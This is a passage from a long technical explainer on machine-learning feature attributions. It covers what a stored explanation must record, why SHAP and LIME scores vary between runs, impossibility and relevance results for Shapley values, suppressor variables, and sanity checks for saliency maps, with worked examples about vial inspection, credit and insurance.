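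A sharper map would help distinguish the crack from the code if they were a few millimetres apart, but it wouldn't help if the lamp's reflection lay along the crack, because both would occupy the same pixels. Location also gives little information about colour, texture or overall brightness, or about something that is missing, such as a stopper.

A heat map also does not show how the features work together. Suppose the model can identify the production line only from the code, and the map gives 0.45 to a particle and 0.35 to the code. The vial formula from the first section produces these scores if its joint term is divided equally between the two features. An additive model, which adds 0.45 for a particle and 0.35 for the code to a starting score of 0.10, produces them too. But for a contaminated vial from line A, the vial formula gives a score of 0.40 and accepts the vial, while the additive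 model gives 0.55 and rejects it.

A heat map can't show that the model rejected the vial because of the crack. At best, it shows that something on the neck raised the score. The reviewer sees a crack there in the photograph and assumes it was the cause, so it is easy to approve a model that relies on a shortcut feature that happens to be near a real defect.

A heat map is more useful when nothing in the bright area could justify the model's decision. If the brightest patch is on the conveyor belt, a reviewer doesn't need to know whether the model responded to a shadow or a scratch, because neither is a reason to reject the vial. To test the patch on the neck, an engineer could remove the code from the photograph, leave the crack, and run the model again. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 even though the crack is still there, the code mattered.

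## What a stored explanation must contain

The engineer needs the original photograph of the vial and the exact model to remove the code from the image and run the model again. Two years later, the plant's staff may have retrained the model, upgraded the software and forgotten which baseline the heat map used. A stored explanation should contain enough for a stranger to recompute the scores, and to compute new ones with a different baseline if the original was a poor choice.

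*A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026) describes a precedent from clinical trials. Each run of the reporting software produces a list of its parameters and software versions, with a hash of every input and output file. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash, so the plant has to keep the model and the photograph as well.

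### What to keep for each method

| | LIME | KernelSHAP | TreeSHAP | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, exact input, software versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output explained, and its scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline or background data | Training data used for sampling, or cover colour | Background examples | Background examples, or counts in the trees | Baseline picture | None |
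| Value function or equivalent | Bins or segments, kernel width | Interventional or conditional | Interventional or path-dependent | Route from baseline to input | Layer of the network |
| Number of samples | Altered copies | Groups of features | None | Steps along the route | None |
| Random seed | Yes | Yes | Only for drawing background examples | Only for random baselines | No |
| Gap between the scores' sum and the prediction | None, keep the quality of fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

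A stored explanation must contain **the exact input** the model received after any preprocessing. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three age ranges and ran the same model again. The predicted class changed for 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 94%, the class stayed the same, but the SHAP score for age changed by more than rerunning SHAP would normally change it. Someone who had only the original ages could not reproduce those scores.

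**The scale** matters because many models can report either a probability p or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If we read the reject score as a probability, the contaminated vial's SHAP scores, measured against a clean vial from line A, are 0.45 and 0.35. In log-odds, they become 2.42 and 1.98. A line score of 1.98 is hard to interpret if the record doesn't name the scale.

**The gap** is the prediction minus the sum of the base value and the scores. In Patel's experiment, it was never more than a rounding error, because KernelSHAP forces the base value and scores to add up to the prediction. So a gap of zero is no evidence that the background data were suitable or that a second run would give the same scores.

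The total is still useful for finding mix-ups. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of neural networks from separate runs. For one set of loan applicants, the totals from two runs implied predictions that differed by up to 0.22 for the same person, so the runs had not explained the same output.

### A record for the vial

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for studies that report attributions. For SHAP, they regard the first five items as usually necessary to define what the scores mean, and most of the rest as supporting evidence. The table applies the checklist to the contaminated vial from line B, with invented file names. The last four rows add hashes and software versions, which the checklist doesn't include, along with the scores and the gap.

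| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, input and output | Vial model 3.2, photograph 0417, reject score 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, rejected because above 0.50 |
| 2. Features and display | Particle: present. Line: B. Signed scores, not rescaled |
| 3. Baseline or background data | File background-07: 100 clean vials, 50 from each line, average score 0.20 |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
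| 5. Sampling of groups | None, all four groups used |
| 6. Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, dummy, symmetry, linearity |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Exact scores, seed 4711 used to draw the background vials |
| 8. Sanity check | Scores changed when random numbers replaced the model's weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Changing the line to A lowers the reject score to 0.40. Ten runs gave identical scores |
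| 10. Known failure modes | Scores don't show that particle and line act jointly. Background vials from line B alone would hide the line |
| Hashes | One each for the model, photograph and background file |
| Software | Python 3.13.7, shap 0.54.1 |
| Scores | Particle 0.525, line B 0.175 |
| Gap | 0.90 − (0.20 + 0.525 + 0.175) = 0 |

Item 9 is the most informative entry for someone reviewing the model's reasons, because it directly tests the model's reliance on the line. Item 10 requires some knowledge of the data. In Sarpong and Commey's example of a credit model, item 10 is a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect.

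### Why a second run can give different scores

LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples that change from run to run, and an engineer may also draw new background examples. TreeSHAP needs no sampling, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports identical TreeSHAP scores in ten runs on the same input. KernelSHAP's scores had a variance of 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between different models. The scores may therefore be harder to reproduce without the exact model than without the seed.

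The size of the variation depends heavily on the data, the model and the settings. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that even the order of the top three features varied across 100 runs of LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset. Patel found much less variation, but he used the same 40 background examples every time. He ranked the 12 features by the size of their scores in each run, and the typical correlation between two runs' rankings was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

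Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times on a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. They drew 100 new background examples for each run, which is a more realistic test if nobody has kept the originals. All five runs agreed on the most important feature for only 32% of 9,000 people, compared with 92% of people in a smaller German credit dataset. For one applicant in the German data with a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, the five explanations varied as follows:

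| Feature | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Number of existing loans | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

A bank that ran SHAP only once could have told this applicant that existing loans were a main reason for the refusal, or could have left them out, depending on the run. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

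Runs agreed more when they used more background data. For the 9,000 borrowers, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background examples and in 19% with 1,600. Summarising the training data as 100 cluster centres also made the runs agree more, but for a decision tree, the resulting top three features differed from those computed with all 36,000 training examples in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for 100 randomly drawn examples.

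A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed should produce the same draws. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that setting a seed makes LIME repeatable, but Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control which groups it chose when it sampled only some of them. If a program sets one seed for a batch of 1,000 predictions, the 700th explanation also depends on how many random numbers the first 699 used. Patel avoided this problem by giving each explanation its own seed.

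The safest approach is to run the explanation method several times and store the range of each score. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were too few for one dataset.

### Storing a million explanations

The following estimates assume a table with 12 features, 100 segments for LIME on images, and colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each score or table entry takes four bytes, each colour value takes one, and nothing is compressed. All records for a model share one copy of the settings and background data. The times come from Patel, from Hwang and colleagues, and, for images, from the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

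| Method | Inputs | Scores | Time per explanation | Time for a million, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, tree model | 50 MB | 50 MB | 2.5 seconds | 29 days |
| KernelSHAP, neural network on one GPU | 50 MB | 50 MB | 9.6 seconds | 111 days |
| LIME, photographs | 150 GB | 0.4 GB | 1.5 seconds | 17 days |
| Grad-CAM, photographs | 150 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.027 seconds | 7.5 hours |

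Computing costs far more than storage. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the 111 days would cost about $2,700, and five runs per prediction would cost over $13,000. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the million photographs would cost $3 a month. Methods that score every pixel, such as integrated gradients, would add about 200 GB of scores. For tabular data, copying the 100 background examples into every record would take almost 5 GB, about 100 times as much space as the scores.

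The alternative is to store what is needed to recompute an explanation and run the method only when someone asks for one. If 1,000 of a million customers ask, the slowest method in the table takes under three hours. Keeping the inputs and the model also lets an investigator try another baseline or change one feature, which is impossible with the scores alone.

Recomputing an old explanation can fail if the old software no longer runs, and the new scores may differ from those a reviewer or customer saw. A sensible compromise is to keep the inputs, model, background data, settings and a working copy of the software for every prediction, and to store the scores too whenever a person has relied on them. The plant or bank should also recompute a few old explanations after each software upgrade, while it can still fix any problems.

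*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a credit-risk study by Pratama and Tseng (2026), shows the value of storing both SHAP scores and individual predictions. In an earlier draft, they reported that the top five features accounted for almost 75% of the total attribution. They had kept the SHAP scores, so they could correct this to 67.4%. But they had not kept every model's individual predictions, so they could not run the appropriate statistical test for comparing two models on the same applicants.

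### From the scores to the reader

Pratama and Tseng also tested using a language model to turn scores into prose. They averaged SHAP and LIME scores for a loan application and gave the four largest to phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023. On average, the top four features carried 72.3% of an application's SHAP attribution, so the prompt left out over a quarter of it.

Pratama and Tseng checked the text generated for one applicant with a 94% predicted probability of default. The text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, although all three had negative scores, meaning that they lowered the predicted risk. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which equalled the applicant's annual income and had by far the largest score. One case from a small, old model is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But the three checks that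 Pratama and Tseng propose are easy to run on any model: every feature in the text must come from the prompt, the stated direction of its effect must match its score, and the text must mention the top feature. To run these checks later, the bank has to store the prompt and the text with the scores.

An accurate written explanation can still omit something that matters to the applicant. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features in the SHAP scores. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the lender's loan grade, which ranked second and already reflects credit history. A letter based on the top scores would mention the grade but not the default.

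Charts can also fail when the scores behind them are correct. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found that charting software drew labels backwards and broke up connected letters in SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are read from right to left. When they ran text-recognition software on 200 labels per language, its output needed between 0.82 corrections per character for Arabic and 0.98 for Urdu, so the labels were practically unreadable. They did not test human readers.

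A June 2026 update to the plotting library Matplotlib reduced its error rate for Arabic to 0.01. But the update broke a popular workaround, whose error rate rose from 0.01 to 0.84 without any error message. A bank that redraws an old chart with the same scores and the same script could therefore get an unreadable one. The bank should keep the chart the reader saw, along with the scores and feature names as plain text.

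### What explanations can reveal about people

Models often respond a little differently to training examples than to new ones. An outsider can sometimes use this difference to infer whether a person's data were in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Each explanation gives the outsider more numbers to work with than the prediction alone, a risk that Shokri and colleagues have studied.

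SHAP records can expose people more directly, because the background data often consist of real customers' details. A bank can give an applicant the scores and a description of the comparison group, and keep the customers' details in a restricted file. The size of a record can also reveal what it contains. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that an unusually large audit record may indicate a medical image or a long clinical note, and proposes making all audit entries the same size.

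## What mathematics says attributions can show

A plant that has kept the model, the photograph and the settings can recompute its SHAP scores to the last digit, but a reviewer still has to work out what to conclude from them. Several groups of researchers have proved that some tempting conclusions don't follow from the scores, even when the software computes them exactly. The main ideas can be shown with examples small enough to check by hand.

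### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

Even if the brightness of a photograph has a positive score, a brighter lamp would not necessarily raise the reject score further. Suppose a model uses only brightness, which has five levels, all equally common in the background data. The vial in question has brightness 3. The table gives the reject scores of four such models that the plant might have trained.

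| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (this vial) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | SHAP score of brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| D | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Brightness is the only feature that matters, so SHAP assigns it the whole difference between the vial's reject score and the average. That difference is +0.20 in models A, B and C. But if the lamp becomes one level brighter, the reject score rises in A, falls in B and stays the same in C. Model D responds to the brighter lamp exactly as A does, yet brightness has a negative SHAP score in D.

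Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this can happen with any method that is both complete and linear. *Completeness*, another name for the efficiency axiom, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. *Linearity* means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

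The proof has three steps, shown here in simplified form:

1. If a model depends on one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as the output minus the average output. If a model is a sum of such one-feature models, linearity fixes every feature's score in the same way.
2. The average depends on the model's outputs across all the background data, but the response to a small change depends only on outputs near the input. We can therefore change the model far from the input until the score takes the value we want, and leave the response to small changes alone.
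3. Suppose somebody has a rule for turning scores into predictions of whether the output will rise. Models A and B give the rule the same score, so it must answer "rises" with the same probability *p* for both. It is right about A with probability *p* and right about B with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 for every possible rule, and a coin flip does just as well.

The second step requires a class of models that can change in one place without changing in another. Neural networks easily allow this. Linear models don't, because a feature's score is its slope times its distance from the average, so the slope can be worked out from the score and the distance. The step also requires some background data far from the input, because otherwise there is nothing to change.

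The theorem shows that every rule fails for some models, but it doesn't show how often a rule fails for the networks people actually train. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete but does show how the output responds to a tiny change in the input.

Still, the result matters for a review of a model's reasons, because relying on a feature means responding to changes in it. If the five reject scores were 0.90, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.10, brightness would get an attribution of zero for our vial, although one more level of light would raise its reject score from 0.50 to 0.70. Similarly, a negative attribution for income doesn't guarantee that a slightly higher income would help a refused loan applicant.

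Switching to another method with similar axioms is unlikely to solve this. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions.

### High scores for features that could not matter

Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that had no effect on the output being explained. Létoffé and colleagues show this with a model that has two yes-or-no features. Here is their model, with the outputs rescaled to insurance premiums.

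Drivers in a company scheme pay a €600 premium wherever they live. Other drivers pay €700 in the city and €300 in the countryside. All four combinations are equally common, so the average premium is €550. We want to explain the €600 premium of a scheme member who lives in the city.

| What we know about the driver | Expected premium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €550 |
| In the scheme | €600 |
| Lives in the city | €650 |
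| Both | €600 |

Being in the scheme adds €50 if we learn it first and subtracts €50 if we already know that the driver lives in the city, so its average is zero. Living in the city adds €100 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so it scores €50. The explanation therefore attributes the whole €50 to the driver's address. But this driver would also pay €600 in the countryside, whereas leaving the scheme would raise the premium to €700.

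*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes this kind of objection precise with a definition from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise *irrelevant*. For our driver, the only abductive explanation is "in the scheme", so the address is irrelevant.

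*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases also exist among models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, so they don't depend on carefully chosen numbers. For any even number of features from four upwards, at least one such model has an input for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score and a relevant one gets zero. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed examples with continuous inputs and no sudden jumps in the output.

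In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) took two decision trees that others had published and counted the inputs for which at least one irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. This happened for 151 of 768 possible inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningococcal disease, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether a melon is ripe. For five models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

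These figures show that the problem isn't rare, but the calculations treat every combination of feature values as equally common, which isn't true of real patients. A misranking somewhere in the list also doesn't mean that the top feature is wrong. For one patient, the tree's prediction followed from the patient's age together with either the place of residence or the absence of vomiting. Age got the highest score, 0.357, but the absence of a rash, which was irrelevant, ranked second in size at −0.143, ahead of residence and vomiting at 0.045 each.

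The obvious defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to measure relevance. The scheme's score of zero is the average of two real effects, since membership raises the premium compared with the average driver and lowers it compared with other city drivers. Somebody who knows this can interpret the zero correctly, but a customer who reads "main reason: you live in the city" can't, and may move house without gaining anything.

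### Repairing the scores, or replacing them

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the fault to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. Their replacement gives a group of features the value 1 if those features guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. For the driver, "in the scheme" has the value 1 and "lives in the city" has the value 0, so Shapley's formula gives them scores of 1 and 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

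The new scores contain less information in other respects. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they no longer add up to a difference in euros.

Other value functions help only in some cases. If we compare the driver with a city driver outside the scheme, ordinary SHAP gives −€100 to the scheme and zero to the address, as we would want. If we compare them with a countryside driver outside the scheme, SHAP gives €100 to the scheme and €200 to the address. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments on yes-or-no models, SHAP with baselines produced even more misrankings than the version they had criticised.

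As of April 2026, nobody had found an efficient algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly, but a tool called nuSHAP estimates them by sampling. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for lists with nothing in common. When they ranked SHAP's features by the size of their scores, average agreement was 0.84 for iris flower data, 0.31 for census data and zero for pictures of handwritten digits. The iris data have only four features, so the lists were bound to overlap. The two tools measure different things, but we can't tell from the comparison which is better unless we already accept relevance as the standard.

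A reviewer could also skip the scores and read the abductive explanations directly. For the vial model, they are very revealing:

| Vial | Decision | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Particle, line B | reject | Particle and line B |
| Particle, line A | accept | Line A |

The Anchors method can also produce the rule in the first row, but its rules only have to hold for most samples. An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible input, so it includes the line even if contaminated vials from line A are extremely rare. The second row is worse, because it shows the model accepts every vial from line A, whatever is in it.

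Abductive explanations also work in some cases where changing one feature at a time fails. Suppose a vial has both a crack and a particle, and either is enough for rejection. Removing only the crack doesn't change the decision, and neither does removing only the particle, so neither seems to matter. The rejection has two abductive explanations, "crack" and "particle".

The main difficulty is computing them. Efficient algorithms exist for decision trees and several other kinds of model, but the problem is hard in general for neural networks. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If that sample contains no contaminated vials from line A, "particle" alone passes the check, and the explanation again fails to show the shortcut.

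The guarantee may also be too strict for photographs. If even a bizarre arrangement of the pixels outside the explanation would change the decision, the explanation has to include more pixels, and it could easily cover much of the picture.

### When a model is right to use an uninformative feature

A score can also describe a model correctly and still lead a reviewer to reject the model when it is good. Suppose a sensor measures the light from the spot where a particle would glint. Its reading, x₁, is the particle's signal plus the lighting in the hall. A second sensor points at a blank wall, so its reading, x₂, is the lighting alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction removes the lighting and leaves only the signal.

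If the signal is 1 and the lighting is 2, the readings are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, SHAP and integrated gradients both give x₁ a score of +3 and x₂ a score of −2.

The model is right to use the lighting, x₂, because without it no model could tell a contaminated vial in lighting of 2 from a clean vial in lighting of 3. Both produce a reading of 3. A reviewer might reasonably object to a large score for the lighting, since the hall is just as bright for clean vials as for contaminated ones, and x₂ alone therefore can't show whether there is a particle.

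Statisticians call a feature a *suppressor variable* if it improves predictions without being predictive on its own. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may need the patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusually high. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

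Similarly, a high score for a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model discriminates. It may also mean that the model is correcting another measurement for a difference between men and women, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods treat a noisier version of the sensor example. The noise in the two readings has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear model then uses the weights

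w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂

where α is a positive number that sets the overall scale. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two readings is uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights come to about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative reading has the slightly larger weight. A reviewer therefore can't solve the problem by looking only at the top features.

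Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP all give importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues say these methods lack the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives a feature a significant non-zero score only when the feature is statistically associated with the label. They argue that a method must have this property before people can use its attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

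Pattern, one method with the property, scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, which doesn't vary with the lighting, so x₂ scores zero. Pattern was designed for linear models and describes the whole model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces PatternLocal, which extends the idea to single predictions of more complex models.

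A different value function can also give the suppressor a Shapley score of exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues got this result using the trained model's weights and a value function that measures how much of the variation in the labels a group of features accounts for. But this function measures performance over a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain a single prediction.

### Limits of the statistical test

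On its own, the statistical association property is a poor test of whether a model was right for the right reasons. The production line in the vial model is strongly associated with the label, so it passes, but it is still a shortcut. Haufe and colleagues don't present the property as sufficient.

It may not even be necessary in every case.

 

Suppose a plant puts red caps on one drug and blue caps on another, and mix-ups are equally common for both colours and both drugs. Knowing only the cap colour or only the drug then doesn't help predict whether a vial is faulty, but knowing both shows whether the cap matches the drug. A model that compares the two does what an inspector would do, but a test that looks at one feature at a time would count both as uninformative.

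Giving a suppressor a score of zero can also hide a weakness. If dust covers the second light sensor and its reading drops from 2 to 0, the output of x₁ − x₂ jumps from 1 to 3. An engineer who wants to know which sensors have to work needs the score of −2.

The sensor example also shows that "relying on a feature" can mean two things. If an engineer changes the number x₂ in the file and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes, so the model relies on x₂ in the sense defined in the first section. But if someone turns up the real lamp, both readings rise together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. A reviewer should therefore decide whether the test should change a number or the thing the number measures.

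A suppressor can be hard to recognise in photographs. Clark and colleagues point out that a model may need to detect a watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, even if the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs. If a heat map highlights the watermark, the model could therefore be using a shortcut or making a sensible correction. Counting how often the watermark appears with each label would help to tell these apart, but that requires the training data, which an explanation record usually doesn't contain.

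### Asking a question that has an answer

Much of the disagreement comes from asking one set of scores to answer several questions. In the sensor example, the questions have different answers:

| Question | x₁ (signal and lighting) | x₂ (lighting) |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the reading add to the output, compared with a reading of zero? | +3 | −2 |
| Does the output change if only this number changes? | Yes | Yes |
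| Does the reading alone say anything about the label? | Yes | No |
| Is it sensible for the model to use the reading? | Yes | Yes |

SHAP answers the first question correctly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that influence the model from features that are related to the label, which separates the second question from the third. Answering the last question requires knowing how the sensors work.

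Defenders of SHAP can fairly say that most of the counterexamples show people misreading a correct answer. But on this defence, the scores are correct only as a description of how far an output is from the average and how that difference is divided among the features. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model would still reject the vial on another line has to find out some other way.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. They show that this simple approach can outperform complicated attribution methods. In the brightness example, one extra run at level 4 gives 0.60 for model A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C, which distinguishes the three models where SHAP could not.

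Direct tests have drawbacks too. Someone has to think of the feature to change, and in a photograph they have to change it without leaving traces that affect the model. Answering a question about all possible vials may take far more runs than answering one about a single vial. An attribution can still help by suggesting what to test, as long as nobody skips a test because of a low score.

### Rudin's case for readable models

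In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black-box models and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and that one that doesn't must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the features are meaningful, as in a table of loan applicants.

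Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, support the second point with the *Rashomon effect*: many different models often predict almost equally well. If so, a bank can choose a readable one and lose little accuracy. Vidal and Ferry also quote Rudin and colleagues, who wrote in a later paper that "understandable models have understandable flaws." Finding the best model with only a few features is computationally hard, but general-purpose software for such problems is now a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

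Anyone who has the vial model's formula, for example, can see the term that requires both a particle and line B, whatever the baseline. Likewise, someone who can read the rule for insurance premiums doesn't need to divide €50 between the scheme and the address.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is less convincing, because an explanation can be partial without being false. "Scheme members pay €600 wherever they live" leaves out most of the premium model, but it is true. Readable models are also hard to build for raw photographs, since a rule about 50,000 pixel values isn't readable in any useful sense. Vidal and Ferry accept that post-hoc explanations are particularly important where a readable model isn't feasible.

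Haufe and colleagues raise a different objection, that readable models don't solve the problem of suppressors. Even with a model as readable as x₁ − x₂, someone who sees only the formula may think that bright lighting is evidence against a particle. To interpret the minus sign correctly, they have to know how the two readings are related in the data.

The Rashomon effect also limits what a ranking of features can show. Suppose line B always uses camera 2, so that the line and the camera carry the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on the line, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the camera. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then do three things at once: match each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. A ranking that matches both models must put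 the line first for one and the camera first for the other, so it can't stay the same. The proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a computer-checked version.

The two features can get very different attributions even when they are not perfect copies. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between their attributions, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature gets over five times as much credit as the other. For the lasso, a linear method that tends to drop redundant features, the ratio is infinite.

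A plant could make its rankings more stable by combining attributions from many retrained models. But the combined ranking might give the line and the camera equal credit even if the model that inspects the vials uses only one of them. If the plant later moves camera 2 to line A, it needs to know which one the model uses.

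## Checks on trained models

Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind the predictions of a network trained on photographs, so researchers can't check a heat map against one. They can still test whether an attribution behaves as a faithful one should. For example, the map should change if someone destroys what the network has learned, and the reject score should fall if someone covers the areas the map ranks highest. A plant could run most of these tests on its own inspection model.

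### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step, they recomputed the heat map for the same picture and measured its similarity to the original. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but it can only guess on new ones. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same heat map for a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't explain how the second network recognises disease.

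Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. An edge detector would also mark a crack in a vial, and a reviewer might well take that as evidence that the model had used the crack.

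With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the scores became random almost at once. This can happen in a linear model with four pixels, where each pixel's score against a black baseline is its brightness times its weight.

| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Glint | Rim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
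| Random weight | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score, trained model** | **0** | **0** | **0.6** | **0.4** |
| **Score, random model** | **0** | **0** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

If the software shows absolute values, both maps have two dark pixels and two bright ones, and a reader can't tell without the signs that the second model has learned nothing.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces many of the failures to methods that alter the rules of backpropagation. These methods can produce almost the same heat map whatever the network's upper layers contain. Methods that use the true gradient, or only the model's outputs, don't have this fault. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the altered methods more favorably, as showing the information the network took from the picture rather than a score for each pixel.

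### Noise can pass, and good maps can fail

A map does well on the scrambling test if it changes, and random noise changes every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative noise gets excellent results under SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. Part of SSIM measures how much two maps vary together, and this is close to zero for independent noise. Gradient maps of deep networks are also noisy, which may be part of why they pass.

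A faithful map can also stay similar because part of the model's computation survives the test. The test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If the lower layers of an inspection network don't respond to smooth glass, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the glass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have stayed partly similar.

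The choice of pictures also affects the result of such checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may reasonably highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which they knew which area a map should highlight. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, marking the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

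Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing it, so that noise in the map counts for less. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise probably explains only a small part of the differences. The second revision scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

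(entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

Here entropy measures how widely the map's scores spread over a fixed set of bins. This avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

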